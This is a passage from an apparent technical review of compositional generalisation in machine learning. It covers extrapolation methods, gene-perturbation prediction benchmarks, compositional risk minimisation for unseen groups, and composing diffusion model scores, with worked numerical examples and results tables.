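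Filling in a table this way is called *matrix completion*. Classical results assume that the missing cells are scattered at random, but in a compositional shift a whole block is missing. Earlier work on non-random gaps required the table to have exactly low rank, or its components to drop sharply in size after the first few, whereas in real data they usually shrink gradually. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that extrapolation can still succeed if the size of the *i*-th component falls at least as fast as i^−(1+γ), where γ now measures the speed of the decline. Their guarantee for ordinary training requires γ above 3 and learned lists that are numerically well behaved. A two-stage training procedure removes the second requirement and works for any γ above zero, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

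### From an out-of-range input to an unseen pairing

A number beyond the training range doesn't look like an empty cell in a table, but Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, found a way to convert it into one. They describe each input *x* by a known example x′, called the *anchor*, and the difference between the two. The predictor is then bilinear in the difference and the anchor:

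$$h(x) = \langle f(x - x'),\; g(x') \rangle$$

The method is called *transductive* because each prediction refers back to a particular training example. Suppose the training inputs run from 0 to 10 and the new input is 13.

1. In training, draw pairs of examples. For the pair 8 and 3, the network learns to predict the label of 8 from the anchor 3 and the difference 5.
2. For the new input, look for an anchor whose difference from it is close to one that occurred in training. The anchor 8 works, since 13 − 8 = 5. The anchor 1 does not, because it would need a difference of 12.
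3. Predict the label from the anchor 8 and the difference 5. Both occurred in training, but never together.

The method only works for functions that can be written as a sum of a fixed number of products. A square can, because (x′ + Δ)² = x′² + 2x′Δ + Δ², and so can sine waves and exponentials. The method can't predict beyond 20 in this example, because no anchor and difference from the training range add up to more. Close to 20, few training pairs link the anchor with the difference, so the prediction becomes fragile well before the limit.

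If heaters reach full power just beyond the coldest training day, the method still extends the straight line and overestimates electricity demand. Predictions from different anchors should agree if the assumption holds, so an engineer can treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement is weak evidence that the assumption holds, because in this example the predictions from every anchor would fall on the same wrong line.

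Netanyahu and colleagues prove a bound on the error for inputs outside the training range. It applies when the training error is small enough:

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{training error} \times \kappa^2 \left(1 + 64\,\frac{M^4}{\sigma^4}\right)$$

κ grows as training covers the required pairings more thinly, M is the largest size of a true value, and σ² is a lower bound on how much the lists that describe the true function vary along any direction. With κ = 2, M = 1 and σ = 0.5, the multiplier is 4,100. A training error of 0.0001 would guarantee only that the test error stays below 0.41, on a scale where no true value exceeds 1. The bound shows what extrapolation depends on, but it is too loose to use as a safety margin.

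The method also needs inputs whose differences are meaningful, such as positions, where subtracting one from another gives a displacement. Subtracting the pixels of two photographs rarely gives anything useful. To make a simulated robot reach a distant goal, Netanyahu and colleagues choose a recorded demonstration as the anchor, then adjust each of its states by a difference to produce the actions for the new goal.

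### A known rule with unknown parts

Sometimes an engineer knows how the parts combine but not what each part contributes. A graphics program, for instance, places one shape in front of another according to a fixed rule. Wiedemer and colleagues write this case as

$$f(z_1, \dots, z_K) = C\big(\varphi_1(z_1), \dots, \varphi_K(z_K)\big)$$

where the rule C is known and the network learns each part φ from data. Additivity is the special case in which C is a sum. The rule can contain strong interactions, such as one shape hiding another, and these cause no trouble as long as C describes them correctly.

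Every value of every part has to occur in training, in settings where its contribution can be inferred from the output. If a blue square always sits behind a larger red one, the pictures contain no information about the blue square, even though it is in all of them. A similar problem can arise with crops under a "limiting factor" rule, where the yield is the smaller of what the nutrients allow and what the water allows. Suppose the dry plots yield 4 with or without fertiliser, and irrigation alone yields 5. Irrigation raised the yield, so water must have been the limit on the dry plots, and those plots show only that the fertilised soil could support at least 4. With both treatments, the yield could be any number from 4 upwards, even though the rule is known exactly.

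A wrong rule causes similar problems. If real objects cast shadows on one another but C only pastes shapes together, the learned parts may fit every training picture and still give the wrong result for a new pair.

### Reading an interaction from the noise

Data from one-factor-at-a-time trials can't reveal an interaction in the averages, but they contain more than averages. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, use the spread of the outcomes as well. Their method, DExtrI, assumes that the outcome has the form

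$$Y = \sum_j f_j(X_j) + \sum_k g_k\big(\beta_k^{\top} X + h_k(\varepsilon)\big)$$

The first sum adds the separate effects. The second applies each nonlinear function g_k to a weighted sum of the factors plus random noise ε, and the nonlinearity creates the interactions. This model adds the noise before applying g_k, whereas most statistical models add it afterwards.

Suppose soil quality makes yields in the wheat trial vary from plot to plot. If untreated plots range from 2 to 8 tonnes around a typical yield of 4, fertilised plots from 3 to 12 around 6, and irrigated plots from 2.5 to 10 around 5, the spread grows in proportion to the yield. DExtrI assumes that treatments and soil affect yield through the same curve, so the treatments must also multiply the yield, and the predicted yield with both treatments is 7.5 tonnes. If yields in every group instead varied by 2 tonnes in either direction,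 the curve would be a straight line and the prediction would be 7. The best fertilised plots in effect show how the curve behaves at yields that an ordinary plot would reach only with both treatments.

This is consistent with the earlier argument that the three cells can't reveal an interaction, because DExtrI replaces an assumption about the treatments with one about the noise. If the spread came from a weighing scale that is less accurate for heavy loads, the data could look the same even though the treatment effects were additive.

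Šola and colleagues prove that one-factor-at-a-time data determine the whole distribution of outcomes for every combination within the tested ranges if certain assumptions hold. The interaction part must rise steadily with the noise, and the noise must be unbounded in both directions. The main theorem also limits the curves to a family built from exponentials, which excludes plain polynomials, and they give a counterexample for those. The neural networks they train do not enforce all of these conditions.

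Using two collections of drug experiments on cancer cells, they trained the method on single drugs at various doses and tested it on combinations. The errors below are mean squared errors, with outcomes scaled so that the training data have a variance of 1.

| Collection | Single-drug measurements | DExtrI | Additive network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neil, 38 drugs | 11,856 | 1.05 | 1.68 | 2.52 |
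| ALMANAC, 101 drugs | 1,363,939 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

On the smaller collection, DExtrI's error was more than a third lower than the additive network's. Its typical error was still about as large as the standard deviation of the single-drug results, which is a large error for anyone choosing a treatment. On the larger collection, the additive network did best, as expected if most of those drug pairs interact weakly. In a third test, on settings for training neural networks, DExtrI had the lowest average error on seven of eight tasks, using only 39 results per task from varying one setting at a time. On one of those seven tasks, its lead was far smaller than the variation between runs.

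### Predicting the effect of two genes

Biologists face the same problem when studying how genes work together. They can increase the activity, or *expression*, of one gene in a cell and measure how the expression of thousands of others changes. With 20,000 genes there are about 200 million possible pairs, so researchers would like to predict the effect of changing a pair from the effects of changing each gene alone. Several groups have trained large *foundation models* on data from millions of cells, hoping the models would capture how genes interact.

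Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with simple rules. They used experiments by Norman and colleagues on leukaemia cells, which activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs. All 100 single-gene experiments and 62 of the pairs went into the training set, and the other 62 pairs formed the test set. They repeated the comparison with five random splits. Their additive baseline is the rule for the missing cell of a two-by-two table, applied to every measured gene:

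$$\hat{y}^{AB} = y^{A} + y^{B} - y^{\text{control}}$$

Expression is on a logarithmic scale here, so the rule amounts to multiplying the two relative changes. It uses no data on pairs.

All seven models had substantially larger prediction errors than the additive baseline. The main measure was the distance between predicted and actual expression for the 1,000 most active genes, and other measures gave the same result. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, and the developers of one model sent a correction, which made its results worse. Three of the models, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE, were not designed for this task, so the comparison is fairer to the other four: GEARS, CPA, scGPT and scFoundation.

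The additive rule does well because most effects nearly add. In the full set of pairs, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. Biologists often most want to find these interactions, and the additive rule can't predict any of them. The researchers therefore ranked each model's predictions by how far they departed from additivity, and checked how many of the top ones were real interactions. No model did better than a rule that always predicts no change from the control cells. That rule departs furthest from additivity where the single effects are large, and in those cases the joint effect is often smaller than the sum. The deep models also predicted mostly smaller joint effects. They rarely predicted a joint effect larger than the sum, and those predictions were seldom correct.

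For most measured genes, three of the models made nearly the same prediction regardless of which genes the experiment had activated. A model that does this has learned the average effect of an intervention, and its predictions don't help distinguish one pair of activated genes from another.

### The dispute about metrics

Several groups replied that the choice of metric had distorted such comparisons. Most genes hardly respond to any one intervention, so an average over all genes is mostly noise, and a model gains little by getting the few affected genes right. *Diversity by Design (2025)* links this dilution of the signal to models' tendency to make the same prediction for every intervention, and reports improvements from training with weights that emphasise the biologically relevant genes. In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated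 Metrics*, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested on 14 datasets whether each of 13 metrics could separate a good prediction from an uninformative one, and found that mean squared error often could not. On the metrics that passed, deep models beat the rules that predict no change or an average change, but they beat the additive baseline only "in some cases".

A different problem affects *Pearson delta*, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes from control cells. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) points out that many interventions shift cells in a common direction, for instance by halting cell division. In one dataset, 46% of treated cells were in the first phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of control cells. A model can score well by predicting the common shift alone. For gene pairs in which neither gene had appeared in training, a baseline using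 only the average of all treated cells scored 11% higher than the best deep model.

Pearson delta also doesn't measure the size of the predicted changes. When both genes are in the training data, Viñas Torné and colleagues use the average of the two single-gene profiles as their baseline. Its predicted change is exactly half the additive prediction, so both receive the same Pearson delta.

In their November 2025 slides, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze accept that every metric has weaknesses, including their own. They note that squared error is sensitive to outliers, and that scoring only the most affected genes leaves out all the cases where the right answer is no change. For pairs, they say that the share of true interactions found by a model is both interpretable and relevant. The dispute about metrics does not invalidate their original finding on that measure.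 The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the wider question unsettled and recommends choosing metrics to suit the intended use.

Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, have since beaten the additive baseline on some measures with a fairly simple network trained only on single-gene experiments. To predict the outcome for a pair, they apply the network for one gene, feed the result back in for the other, and average the outcomes of the two possible orders. This method combines learned parts using a fixed rule. They used 20 pairs to decide when to stop training and tested on 111 others from the same leukaemia experiments.

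| Result on 111 unseen pairs | OCCAM | Sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson delta (higher is better) | 0.853 | 0.833 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.0123 | 0.0147 |
| Overlap with the truly affected genes (higher is better) | 0.281 | 0.283 |

The error fell by 16%, but the sum of single effects was still better at identifying which pair had produced a given response. Some of the improvement probably has little to do with interactions, because the sum combines two noisy measurements and a trained network smooths out some of that noise. On the 36 pairs whose effects were closest to additive, OCCAM's error was slightly lower than the difference between two halves of the same experiment's cells.

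OCCAM's advantage in Pearson delta was about twice as large on the 36 pairs that departed most from additivity, which suggests that it captures some interactions. But Bendidi and colleagues chose those pairs because the additive rule fits them badly, so almost any reasonable alternative would look better on them. They stress the result for the full set instead. Their four metrics don't include the share of true interactions found, the measure on which the earlier models had failed to beat a prediction of no change.

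## Classifying inputs from a combination that was never seen

The farmer in the wheat trial knows which treatments a plot received and wants to predict the yield. A classifier works in the other direction, from a picture to the kind of bird it shows. In case B, it has to recognise waterbirds on land after training on the other three groups.

### Why the missing group gets a probability of zero

Suppose a network has four outputs, one for each combination of bird and background. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct group. In case B, "waterbird on land" is never the correct group during training, so giving it any probability leaves less for the correct one. Training therefore pushes its probability towards zero for every image. More data won't help because, as Mahajan and colleagues explain, zero is the correct probability under the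 training distribution.

Most classifiers have outputs only for the bird type, which hides the problem without solving it. All the waterbirds in training are on water, so a well-trained network learns

$$P_{\text{train}}(\text{waterbird} \mid x) = P_{\text{train}}(\text{waterbird on water} \mid x)$$

It will label a waterbird on land correctly only if the picture fits "waterbird on water" better than it fits "landbird" on either background.

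Neither remedy from case A accounts for the missing group. The group's share of the training data is zero, and multiplying that by a group weight still gives zero. Group DRO minimises the largest group loss in training, and a group with no examples has no loss to include.

Training for the worst known group can harm a group left out of the objective. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that every division of the data contains at least one group such that, if it is left out, either ordinary training already minimises the worst loss over the remaining groups, or some solution of group DRO does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training does. The omitted group in this proof has examples in the training data and lacks only a label, so ordinary training still learns from it, which is not possible for a group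 with no examples.

Invariance methods fail for a different reason. A classifier could recognise waterbirds by shape alone or by shape and background together.

| Rule: predict "waterbird" if the image has | Waterbird on water | Landbird on water | Landbird on land | Waterbird on land (missing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A waterbird's shape | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| A waterbird's shape and a water background | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

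If each background is an environment, both rules have zero error in both environments. V-REx therefore has no difference in risk to penalise, and IRM has no environment in which a different final layer would do better. In the electricity example, a third town was enough to expose the unreliable meter, but here more environments don't help if they contain only the same three groups, because the two rules disagree only about the fourth.

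### Adding log-densities

To choose between such rules, Mahajan and colleagues make an assumption about how bird and background combine. They use one energy function for the bird and one for the background, as in composable generation. The probability density of an image *x* in a group is

$$p(x \mid \text{bird}, \text{background}) = \frac{\exp\big(-E_1(x, \text{bird}) - E_2(x, \text{background})\big)}{Z(\text{bird}, \text{background})}$$

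where Z, the *partition function*, is the number that makes the density integrate to one. The logarithm of the density is then a sum of one term for the bird, one for the background and a constant. This means that the rule for the missing cell of a two-by-two table applies to the log-density of every possible image:

$$\log p(x \mid \text{waterbird, land}) = \log p(x \mid \text{waterbird, water}) + \log p(x \mid \text{landbird, land}) - \log p(x \mid \text{landbird, water}) + \text{constant}$$

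Assuming that energies add up is much weaker than assuming that the images themselves do. Mahajan and colleagues compare it with earlier proofs of compositional generalisation, which assume that each combination of attributes produces exactly one image, the sum of one part per attribute. The pixels of an image are rarely a sum of separate parts for shape, size and colour. With additive energies, each term measures how well the image matches one attribute, and an image is likely if it matches the shape, size and colour. The same form can describe text, with one energy for toxic language and another for the demographic group that a comment mentions.

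But the assumption still excludes some interactions, because it implies that changing the background multiplies the odds of "waterbird" against "landbird" by the same factor for every image. Suppose live waterbirds hide their legs on water and show them on land, while landbirds always show theirs. Visible legs are then evidence for a landbird in training, and a classifier that assumes additivity will also treat them as evidence for a landbird in pictures taken on land, where they are misleading. The Waterbirds dataset has no such interaction because its birds are pasted cut-outs, so it suits the assumption unusually well.

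### Four bell curves

A small example from Mahajan and colleagues replaces images with points in a plane. Each group is a two-dimensional bell curve with a variance of one in each direction. In the terms of case B, the first coordinate of a group's mean is −1 for waterbirds and +1 for landbirds, and the second is −1 for land and +1 for water. The missing group, waterbirds on land, should then be centred at (−1, −1).

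A group's log-density at a point is minus half the squared distance from its centre, plus a constant that is the same for all four groups. At the point (−1, −1), the three seen groups have these values:

| Seen group | Centre | Squared distance | Log-density without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (−1, +1) | 4 | −2 |
| Landbird on land | (+1, −1) | 4 | −2 |
| Landbird on water | (+1, +1) | 8 | −4 |

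Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives −2 − 2 + 4 = 0, which is the true value for a bell curve at its centre. The formula is also exact at every other point.

Ordinary training does badly on the missing group. If the three seen groups are equally common, the bird-type classifier that is most accurate on the training data gets only 46% of the missing group right. Near (−1, −1), points from "landbird on land" are as common in training as points from "waterbird on water", so the few points from "landbird on water" make "landbird" the more likely label. Once the fourth bell curve is added, the best rule is to predict "waterbird" whenever the first coordinate is negative. This rule gets 84% of each group right, including the missing one.

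Now suppose that bird and background interact, so that the true centre of the missing group is (−2, −2). The three seen groups are unchanged, so the method still places the missing group at (−1, −1). The density it estimates at the true centre is 37% of the correct value. Most labels are still correct, because 98% of the group has a negative first coordinate. If the interaction had moved the centre to (0.5, −1) instead, the same rule would label only 31% of the group correctly. We can't tell from the training data which of these cases holds.

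### Compositional risk minimisation

Working with densities directly is impractical for photographs, because the partition function is an integral over all possible images. *Compositional risk minimisation* (CRM), the method that Mahajan and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2025, needs only a classifier. For the birds, it has four steps:

1. Count the groups and compute each one's share of the training data, p_g.
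2. Train a network that turns an image into four energies, one for each bird type and one for each background. The score for a group is $-E_1 - E_2 + \log p_g - B_g$, where B_g is an adjustable *bias* for that group. The network learns to name the correct group among the three that have images.
3. Compute a new bias, B*, for all four groups from the training images.
4. At test time, replace B_g with B* and the training shares with equal shares of one quarter. Convert the four scores into probabilities and add the two probabilities for each bird type.

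Step 2 never uses the missing group, but it trains both energies that the group needs. The waterbird energy comes from waterbirds on water, and the land energy from landbirds on land.

The bias B_g serves as the partition function, and training can't determine it for a group without images. It also can't be found by adding two of the known biases and subtracting the third, because partition functions don't follow the additive rule. Suppose each group is a one-dimensional bell curve centred on zero, with a precision (one divided by the variance) of 10 for each of the two groups to be added and 1 for the group to be subtracted. The missing group should then have a precision of 10 + 10 − 1 = 19. A bell curve's height is proportional to the square root of its precision, so the missing group's relative height should be √19, or about 4.4. Adding and subtracting the biases amounts to multiplying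 the first two heights and dividing by the third, which gives 10, about 2.3 times the correct value.

CRM instead estimates the missing constant from an average over the *n* training images:

$$B^*(g) = \log \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(-E_g(x_i))}{\sum_{h \text{ seen}} \exp(-E_h(x_i) + \log p_h - B_h)}$$

Here E_g is the sum of the two energies for group *g*, and the denominator is proportional to the density of image x_i in the training data. Dividing by it converts an average over training images into an integral over all images, which is the same step that justifies importance weighting. CRM therefore still depends on a form of shared support, because the missing group's images must be possible, however unlikely, as images of the other groups. Mahajan and colleagues assume that every image has a positive density in every group.

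With limited data, this can make the estimate noisy. In the example with four bell curves, a training point at (−1, −1) counts about 10 times as much as the average point in estimating the missing group's bias, and one at (−2, −2) counts 81 times as much. A few unusual training images could therefore determine much of the estimated bias.

Mahajan and colleagues prove that CRM gives exactly the right probabilities for the test distribution under four conditions. The energies must add, the missing combination must lie in the discrete affine hull of the seen ones, the engineer must know how common each group is at test time, and the classifier from step 2 must be correct for every possible image. The last condition is hard to meet because it includes images that resemble waterbirds on land, which are almost absent from the training data.

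They also show that the second condition is necessary. As with additive predictions of a number, many sets of energies can fit the training data equally well but differ for groups outside the hull.

### Removing one group at a time

Standard benchmarks can't test this, because their training sets usually include every group. Mahajan and colleagues therefore removed one group at a time from the training and validation data of five datasets and left the test data unchanged. A sixth dataset, NICO++, has photographs of 60 kinds of object in 6 contexts. Its training set already lacks 23 of the 360 combinations, so they removed those from the validation data only. This gives 35 training sets across the six datasets. For each method, they tried five random settings, chose the one with the highest average accuracy over the remaining validation groups, and ran the experiment with three random seeds.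 All the methods started from the same pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text.

The table gives worst-group accuracy with all groups in training and with one removed, averaged over the choice of removed group. *LC* and *sLA* are two versions of logit adjustment that use group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds: all groups | One removed | CelebA: all groups | One removed | MultiNLI: all groups | One removed |
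|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.3% | 43.0% | 52.0% | 39.0% | 68.0% | 7.5% |
| Group DRO | 87.3% | 42.3% | 91.0% | 67.8% | 57.0% | 34.3% |
| IRM | 72.3% | 28.7% | 67.7% | 40.1% | 54.3% | 8.1% |
| V-REx | 84.3% | 45.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 69.7% | 4.1% |
| LC | 88.7% | 75.5% | 90.0% | 57.4% | 74.3% | 54.3% |
| sLA | 89.7% | 77.3% | 86.7% | 57.4% | 71.7% | 55.0% |
| CRM | 86.0% | 78.7% | 89.0% | 81.8% | 74.7% | 58.7% |

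On Waterbirds, removing a group lowers group DRO's score by 45 points, leaving it no better than ordinary training, while CRM's score falls by 7. The invariance methods also lose most of their advantage, and IRM falls well below ordinary training. When all groups are present, CRM has no comparable lead, and on Waterbirds it scores slightly lower than group DRO and both versions of logit adjustment.

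The differences are smaller on the other three datasets. On MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs indoors and outdoors, CRM scored 73.4% and the next best method 68.2%. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, it scored 67.9% against 65.7%. On NICO++, it scored 40.3% against 37.3% for V-REx, a gap smaller than the 4.3-point standard error of each score.

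### Which group is missing makes a difference

The averages hide large differences between one removed group and another. These are the results for Waterbirds:

| Removed group | Ordinary training | Group DRO | sLA | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 67.0% | 59.7% | 82.3% | 83.0% |
| Landbird on water | 28.0% | 11.7% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on land (case B) | 38.3% | 67.0% | 79.3% | 83.7% |
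| Waterbird on water | 38.7% | 31.0% | 69.0% | 75.0% |

In case B, group DRO beats ordinary training by 29 points even though the missing group, waterbirds on land, never enters its objective. It gives more weight to the 184 landbirds on water, which are evidence against classifying by background. This helps indirectly with waterbirds on land, though it is not guaranteed to. When landbirds on water are missing instead, the only direct evidence against relying on the background is 56 waterbirds on land, and group DRO scores 16 points lower than ordinary training.

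Mahajan and colleagues emphasise each method's worst case, which is 73.0% for CRM and 69.0% for LC, but these figures come from removing different groups. sLA beats CRM by almost 6 points when landbirds on water are missing, and CRM beats sLA by 6 when waterbirds on water are missing. Over all four cases, CRM leads sLA by 1.4 points, about the size of the standard errors.

Logit adjustment does surprisingly well, although it makes no explicit assumption about the missing group. sLA corrects the score of each bird type by its share of the training images with the same background. In case B, no training image shows a waterbird on land. If the engineer applies the correction during training, the network therefore gets every landbird on land right automatically and learns nothing from these images, so it has to learn the difference between the birds from the images on water. With additive energies,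 the odds between two birds depend on the background only through a constant, so what the network learns on water also applies on land, apart from that constant. In the example with four bell curves, the constants are equal, and this procedure would find the best possible classifier. This may explain why sLA comes so close to CRM on Waterbirds.

By the same argument, logit adjustment should fail when blond women are missing from CelebA, because the network then has to learn what blond hair looks like from men, few of whom are blond in this dataset. In this case sLA scores 21.3%, against 73.3% for CRM and 71.7% for group DRO. When blond men are missing, CRM scores 88.0%, almost as high as with all groups in training, while sLA scores 54.7% and group DRO 51.7%. Rare groups such as blond men are the most likely to be missing in practice, so this second result is probably the best evidence for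 CRM.

MultiNLI gives weaker support. Group DRO's average of 34.3% covers two very different cases. When the removed group consists of sentence pairs without a negation word, which make up most of their class, group DRO scores between 0% and 1.7% and CRM between 31.0% and 63.5%. When the removed group has a negation word, group DRO scores between 57.3% and 74.0% and CRM between 62.3% and 72.7%. Most of CRM's advantage over group DRO on this dataset comes from removing groups so large that few engineers would lack examples of them.

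### What the bias and the prior contribute

Mahajan and colleagues also tested CRM with the bias from ordinary training in place of B*, and worst-group accuracy fell on all six datasets. The learned bias for a missing group is essentially arbitrary, because the training data has no images of that group to correct it.

| Worst-group accuracy, groups missing | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MultiNLI | CivilComments | NICO++ |
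|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRM with the learned bias | 55.7% | 58.9% | 58.7% | 30.4% | 52.4% | 31.0% |
| CRM with B* | 78.7% | 81.8% | 73.4% | 58.7% | 67.9% | 40.3% |

Making the group proportions equal is therefore not enough. Without a suitable constant, the missing group's score can be too high or too low for every image.

The assumption that groups have equal shares at test time also matters. Another variant kept B* but used the true proportions of the groups in the test data. On CelebA, average accuracy rose from 91.1% to 94.3%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 81.8% to 34.1%, a larger fall than the learned bias caused. If blond men are rare at test time, a classifier that accounts for this will predict "blond" for a man only on strong evidence, which reduces mistakes overall but increases them among blond men. The engineer has to decide whether average or worst-group accuracy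 is more important, and part of CRM's high worst-group accuracy comes from that choice rather than from a better model of the missing group.

It is also hard to tell how much of the effect of adding more attributes comes from missing groups. A version of CelebA with glasses, hats and earrings as extra attributes has 32 groups. With one group removed, CRM scored 63.2%, and the next best method, LC, scored 34.3%. But group DRO scored 0% on this version even with all the groups in training, so very small groups are a problem there even when none are missing. CRM has an advantage with both small and missing groups because it learns one energy for each value of each attribute, whereas the other methods treat every combination of the four clues as a separate value.

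Mahajan and colleagues also tested how many groups CRM needs for training, using artificial data with up to 2,500 groups. With two attributes, CRM trained on 20% of the groups reached about 90% accuracy across all groups, less than 10 points below its accuracy when trained on every group. They generated these data from additive energies, so the experiment tests the algorithm but not whether real data fit that assumption.

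CRM also requires a label for every attribute of every training image, including the background. Mahajan and colleagues call this a key limitation and suggest combining CRM with methods that infer the labels.

### Independent tests

All the CRM scores above come from its developers. Other researchers have confirmed that older methods fail when groups are missing. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports results on Waterbirds with and without the two minority groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 82.2% with these groups and 27.6% without them. Removing both groups is a harder test than case B, because it leaves two of the four cells empty and the missing groups lie outside the discrete affine hull.

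*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) calls the extreme case in which whole groups are absent "perfect spurious correlation". In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), ordinary training scored 64.9% on the usual Waterbirds data and 46.4% on a version in which bird and background always match. Learning from Failure, a method that needs no group labels, fell from 79.1% to 61.5%. These scores are well above zero even though the training labels do not distinguish the bird from its background, probably because the pretrained network had already learned to recognise objects in other photographs.

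A further test confirms that invariance methods don't solve the problem. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) treats each combination of bird and background in Waterbirds as an environment, trains on three of them and tests on the fourth, landbirds on water. Ordinary training classified 54.8% of the test images correctly, IRM 48.8%, group DRO 47.9% and V-REx 47.8%. Adding an information bottleneck to IRM made little difference, at 48.5%. Some methods that make features from different environments more alike did better, the best reaching 68.6%, but others fell below 20%.

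### Does additivity hold in pretrained features?

CRM computes its energies from the features of a pretrained network, so the assumption has to hold for those features rather than for pixels. Suppose an image's features are the sum of a vector for the bird, a vector for the background and random noise with the same bell-shaped distribution in every group. The groups then have the same structure as the four bell curves, and their energies add exactly.

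There is some evidence that real networks come close to this. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) measures how well the features of pretrained vision models fit such a sum. It also trains linear classifiers on 10% of all combinations and tests them on unseen ones. Models whose features were closer to a sum recognised unseen combinations better. This is a correlation across models, so an engineer can use it to choose a network but can't conclude that the sum is exact for a particular missing group.

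Pretraining alone doesn't guarantee success. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), all the pretrained models did better on unseen combinations than a network trained from scratch. They still struggled, though, and did better when the training set covered more combinations. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) finds that generalisation varies widely between pairs of attributes. Almost no architecture generalised properly to new combinations of shape and size in any of the datasets that had both. A model can therefore have a good average over many pairs but do poorly on the pair the engineer needs.

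### Later approaches

*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) extends the theory beyond a simple sum of energies. It states that two models that agree on all the observed conditions must also agree on an unseen one exactly when the equations linking their energies in the observed conditions also hold in the new one. As with CRM, the training data can establish agreement on the observed conditions, but extending that agreement to the new condition requires an assumption.

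Another approach is a system that recognises the parts of an object separately and can abstain. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) tests this on classes that are absent from the training data but whose parts all appear there in other classes. The datasets include birds and traffic signs, with 49 of the 244 types of sign held out in each trial. An ordinary ResNet-18 can't name a held-out class because it has no output for it. The paper reports the error rate among certified predictions and the *coverage*, which is the share of inputs for which the system makes a certified prediction. The approach suits an engineer who would rather send an unfamiliar traffic sign to a person than risk a wrong label.

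The missing images can also be generated. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) addresses the same compositional shift by training a generative model to produce examples of every combination, including blond women when CelebA lacks them. This gives the classifier images of the missing combination, but they are only as accurate as the generator's assumption about how hair colour and gender combine.

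## Generating data for a combination that was never seen

A system only has to tell one bird from another to classify the missing birds in case B, but to generate a picture of a waterbird on land, it needs the whole distribution of such pictures, including postures and shadows that the training data never showed for that combination. The older method builds this distribution by adding up models of the separate specifications. A framework from 2026 starts instead from the features that make each specification true.

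### Adding scores

Most image generators are *diffusion models*. In training, a network learns to remove random noise that has been added to pictures. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. The network's output amounts to a *score*, the gradient of the log-density, which is the direction to change the pixels to make the picture more probable.

An energy is a negative log-density up to a constant, so adding energies means adding scores. To get an oil painting of a particular dog, an engineer can combine a model of the dog's photographs, a model of oil paintings and a model of pictures in general:

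$$\nabla \log \hat p(x) = \nabla \log p_{\text{dog}}(x) + \nabla \log p_{\text{oil}}(x) - \nabla \log p_{\text{all}}(x)$$

The constant has zero gradient, so the partition function that complicates classification doesn't matter here. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the two specifications are independent given the picture, which is true when the picture alone determines whether each one holds. But under that assumption, it describes the pictures in p_all that meet both specifications, so p_all has to contain some.

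*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) shows why multiplying two models' distributions can fail to generate a combination that neither model was trained on. Suppose one model covers scenes with a single object in the lower-left corner, and another covers scenes with a single object in the upper-right corner. A scene with two objects has zero probability under both models, so it also has zero probability under their product.

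They tested this on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes with simple objects, by adding the scores for up to nine locations. When they subtracted the score for single objects at random locations (p_all in the formula), the results often contained no objects, probably because the model for each location has also learned that the other eight are empty. When they subtracted the score for an empty scene instead, the method drew several objects in the right places, though quality declined as the number of objects grew. The model for the lower-left corner, for example, matches the empty scene everywhere else, so the subtraction leaves only the change in that corner.

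### When the sum is correct

Bradley and colleagues call a result a *projective composition* if it matches each model in the aspect the engineer wants to keep from that model. The dog in the generated pictures should vary as it does in its photographs, and the style should vary as it does among the oil paintings. This definition allows pictures that neither model could produce alone.

The paper proves that adding scores achieves this, and that an ordinary diffusion sampler works, if the pixels divide into separate blocks that are independent of one another in the background model. Each model may change only its own block, independently of the other pixels, and must match the background model elsewhere. CLEVR scenes meet these conditions only roughly, because objects cast shadows and hide one another.

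A painting style affects every pixel, so no such division exists for the dog in oils. A second theorem shows that the formula still gives the right distribution if some invertible transformation turns the pixels into features that divide into blocks. The engineer doesn't need to know the transformation. "Dog" and "horse" both determine the animal in the picture, so they affect the same features rather than separate blocks. When Bradley and colleagues added those two scores in SDXL, a text-to-image model, it produced a strange picture, but it combined a dog and a red hat well.

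The second theorem doesn't guarantee that a diffusion sampler will reach the right distribution, because the sampler adds scores of noisy pictures. For example, if we leave out the background model for simplicity, the product of two bell curves centred on zero, each with a variance of 1, has a variance of 0.5. Adding noise with a variance of 1 to that product gives the correct variance, 1.5. Adding the noisy scores instead gives a variance of 1, because the noise first raises each curve's variance to 2. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) makes the same point about averaged scores, and *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) notes that the error remains even when each model has learned its own distribution perfectly.

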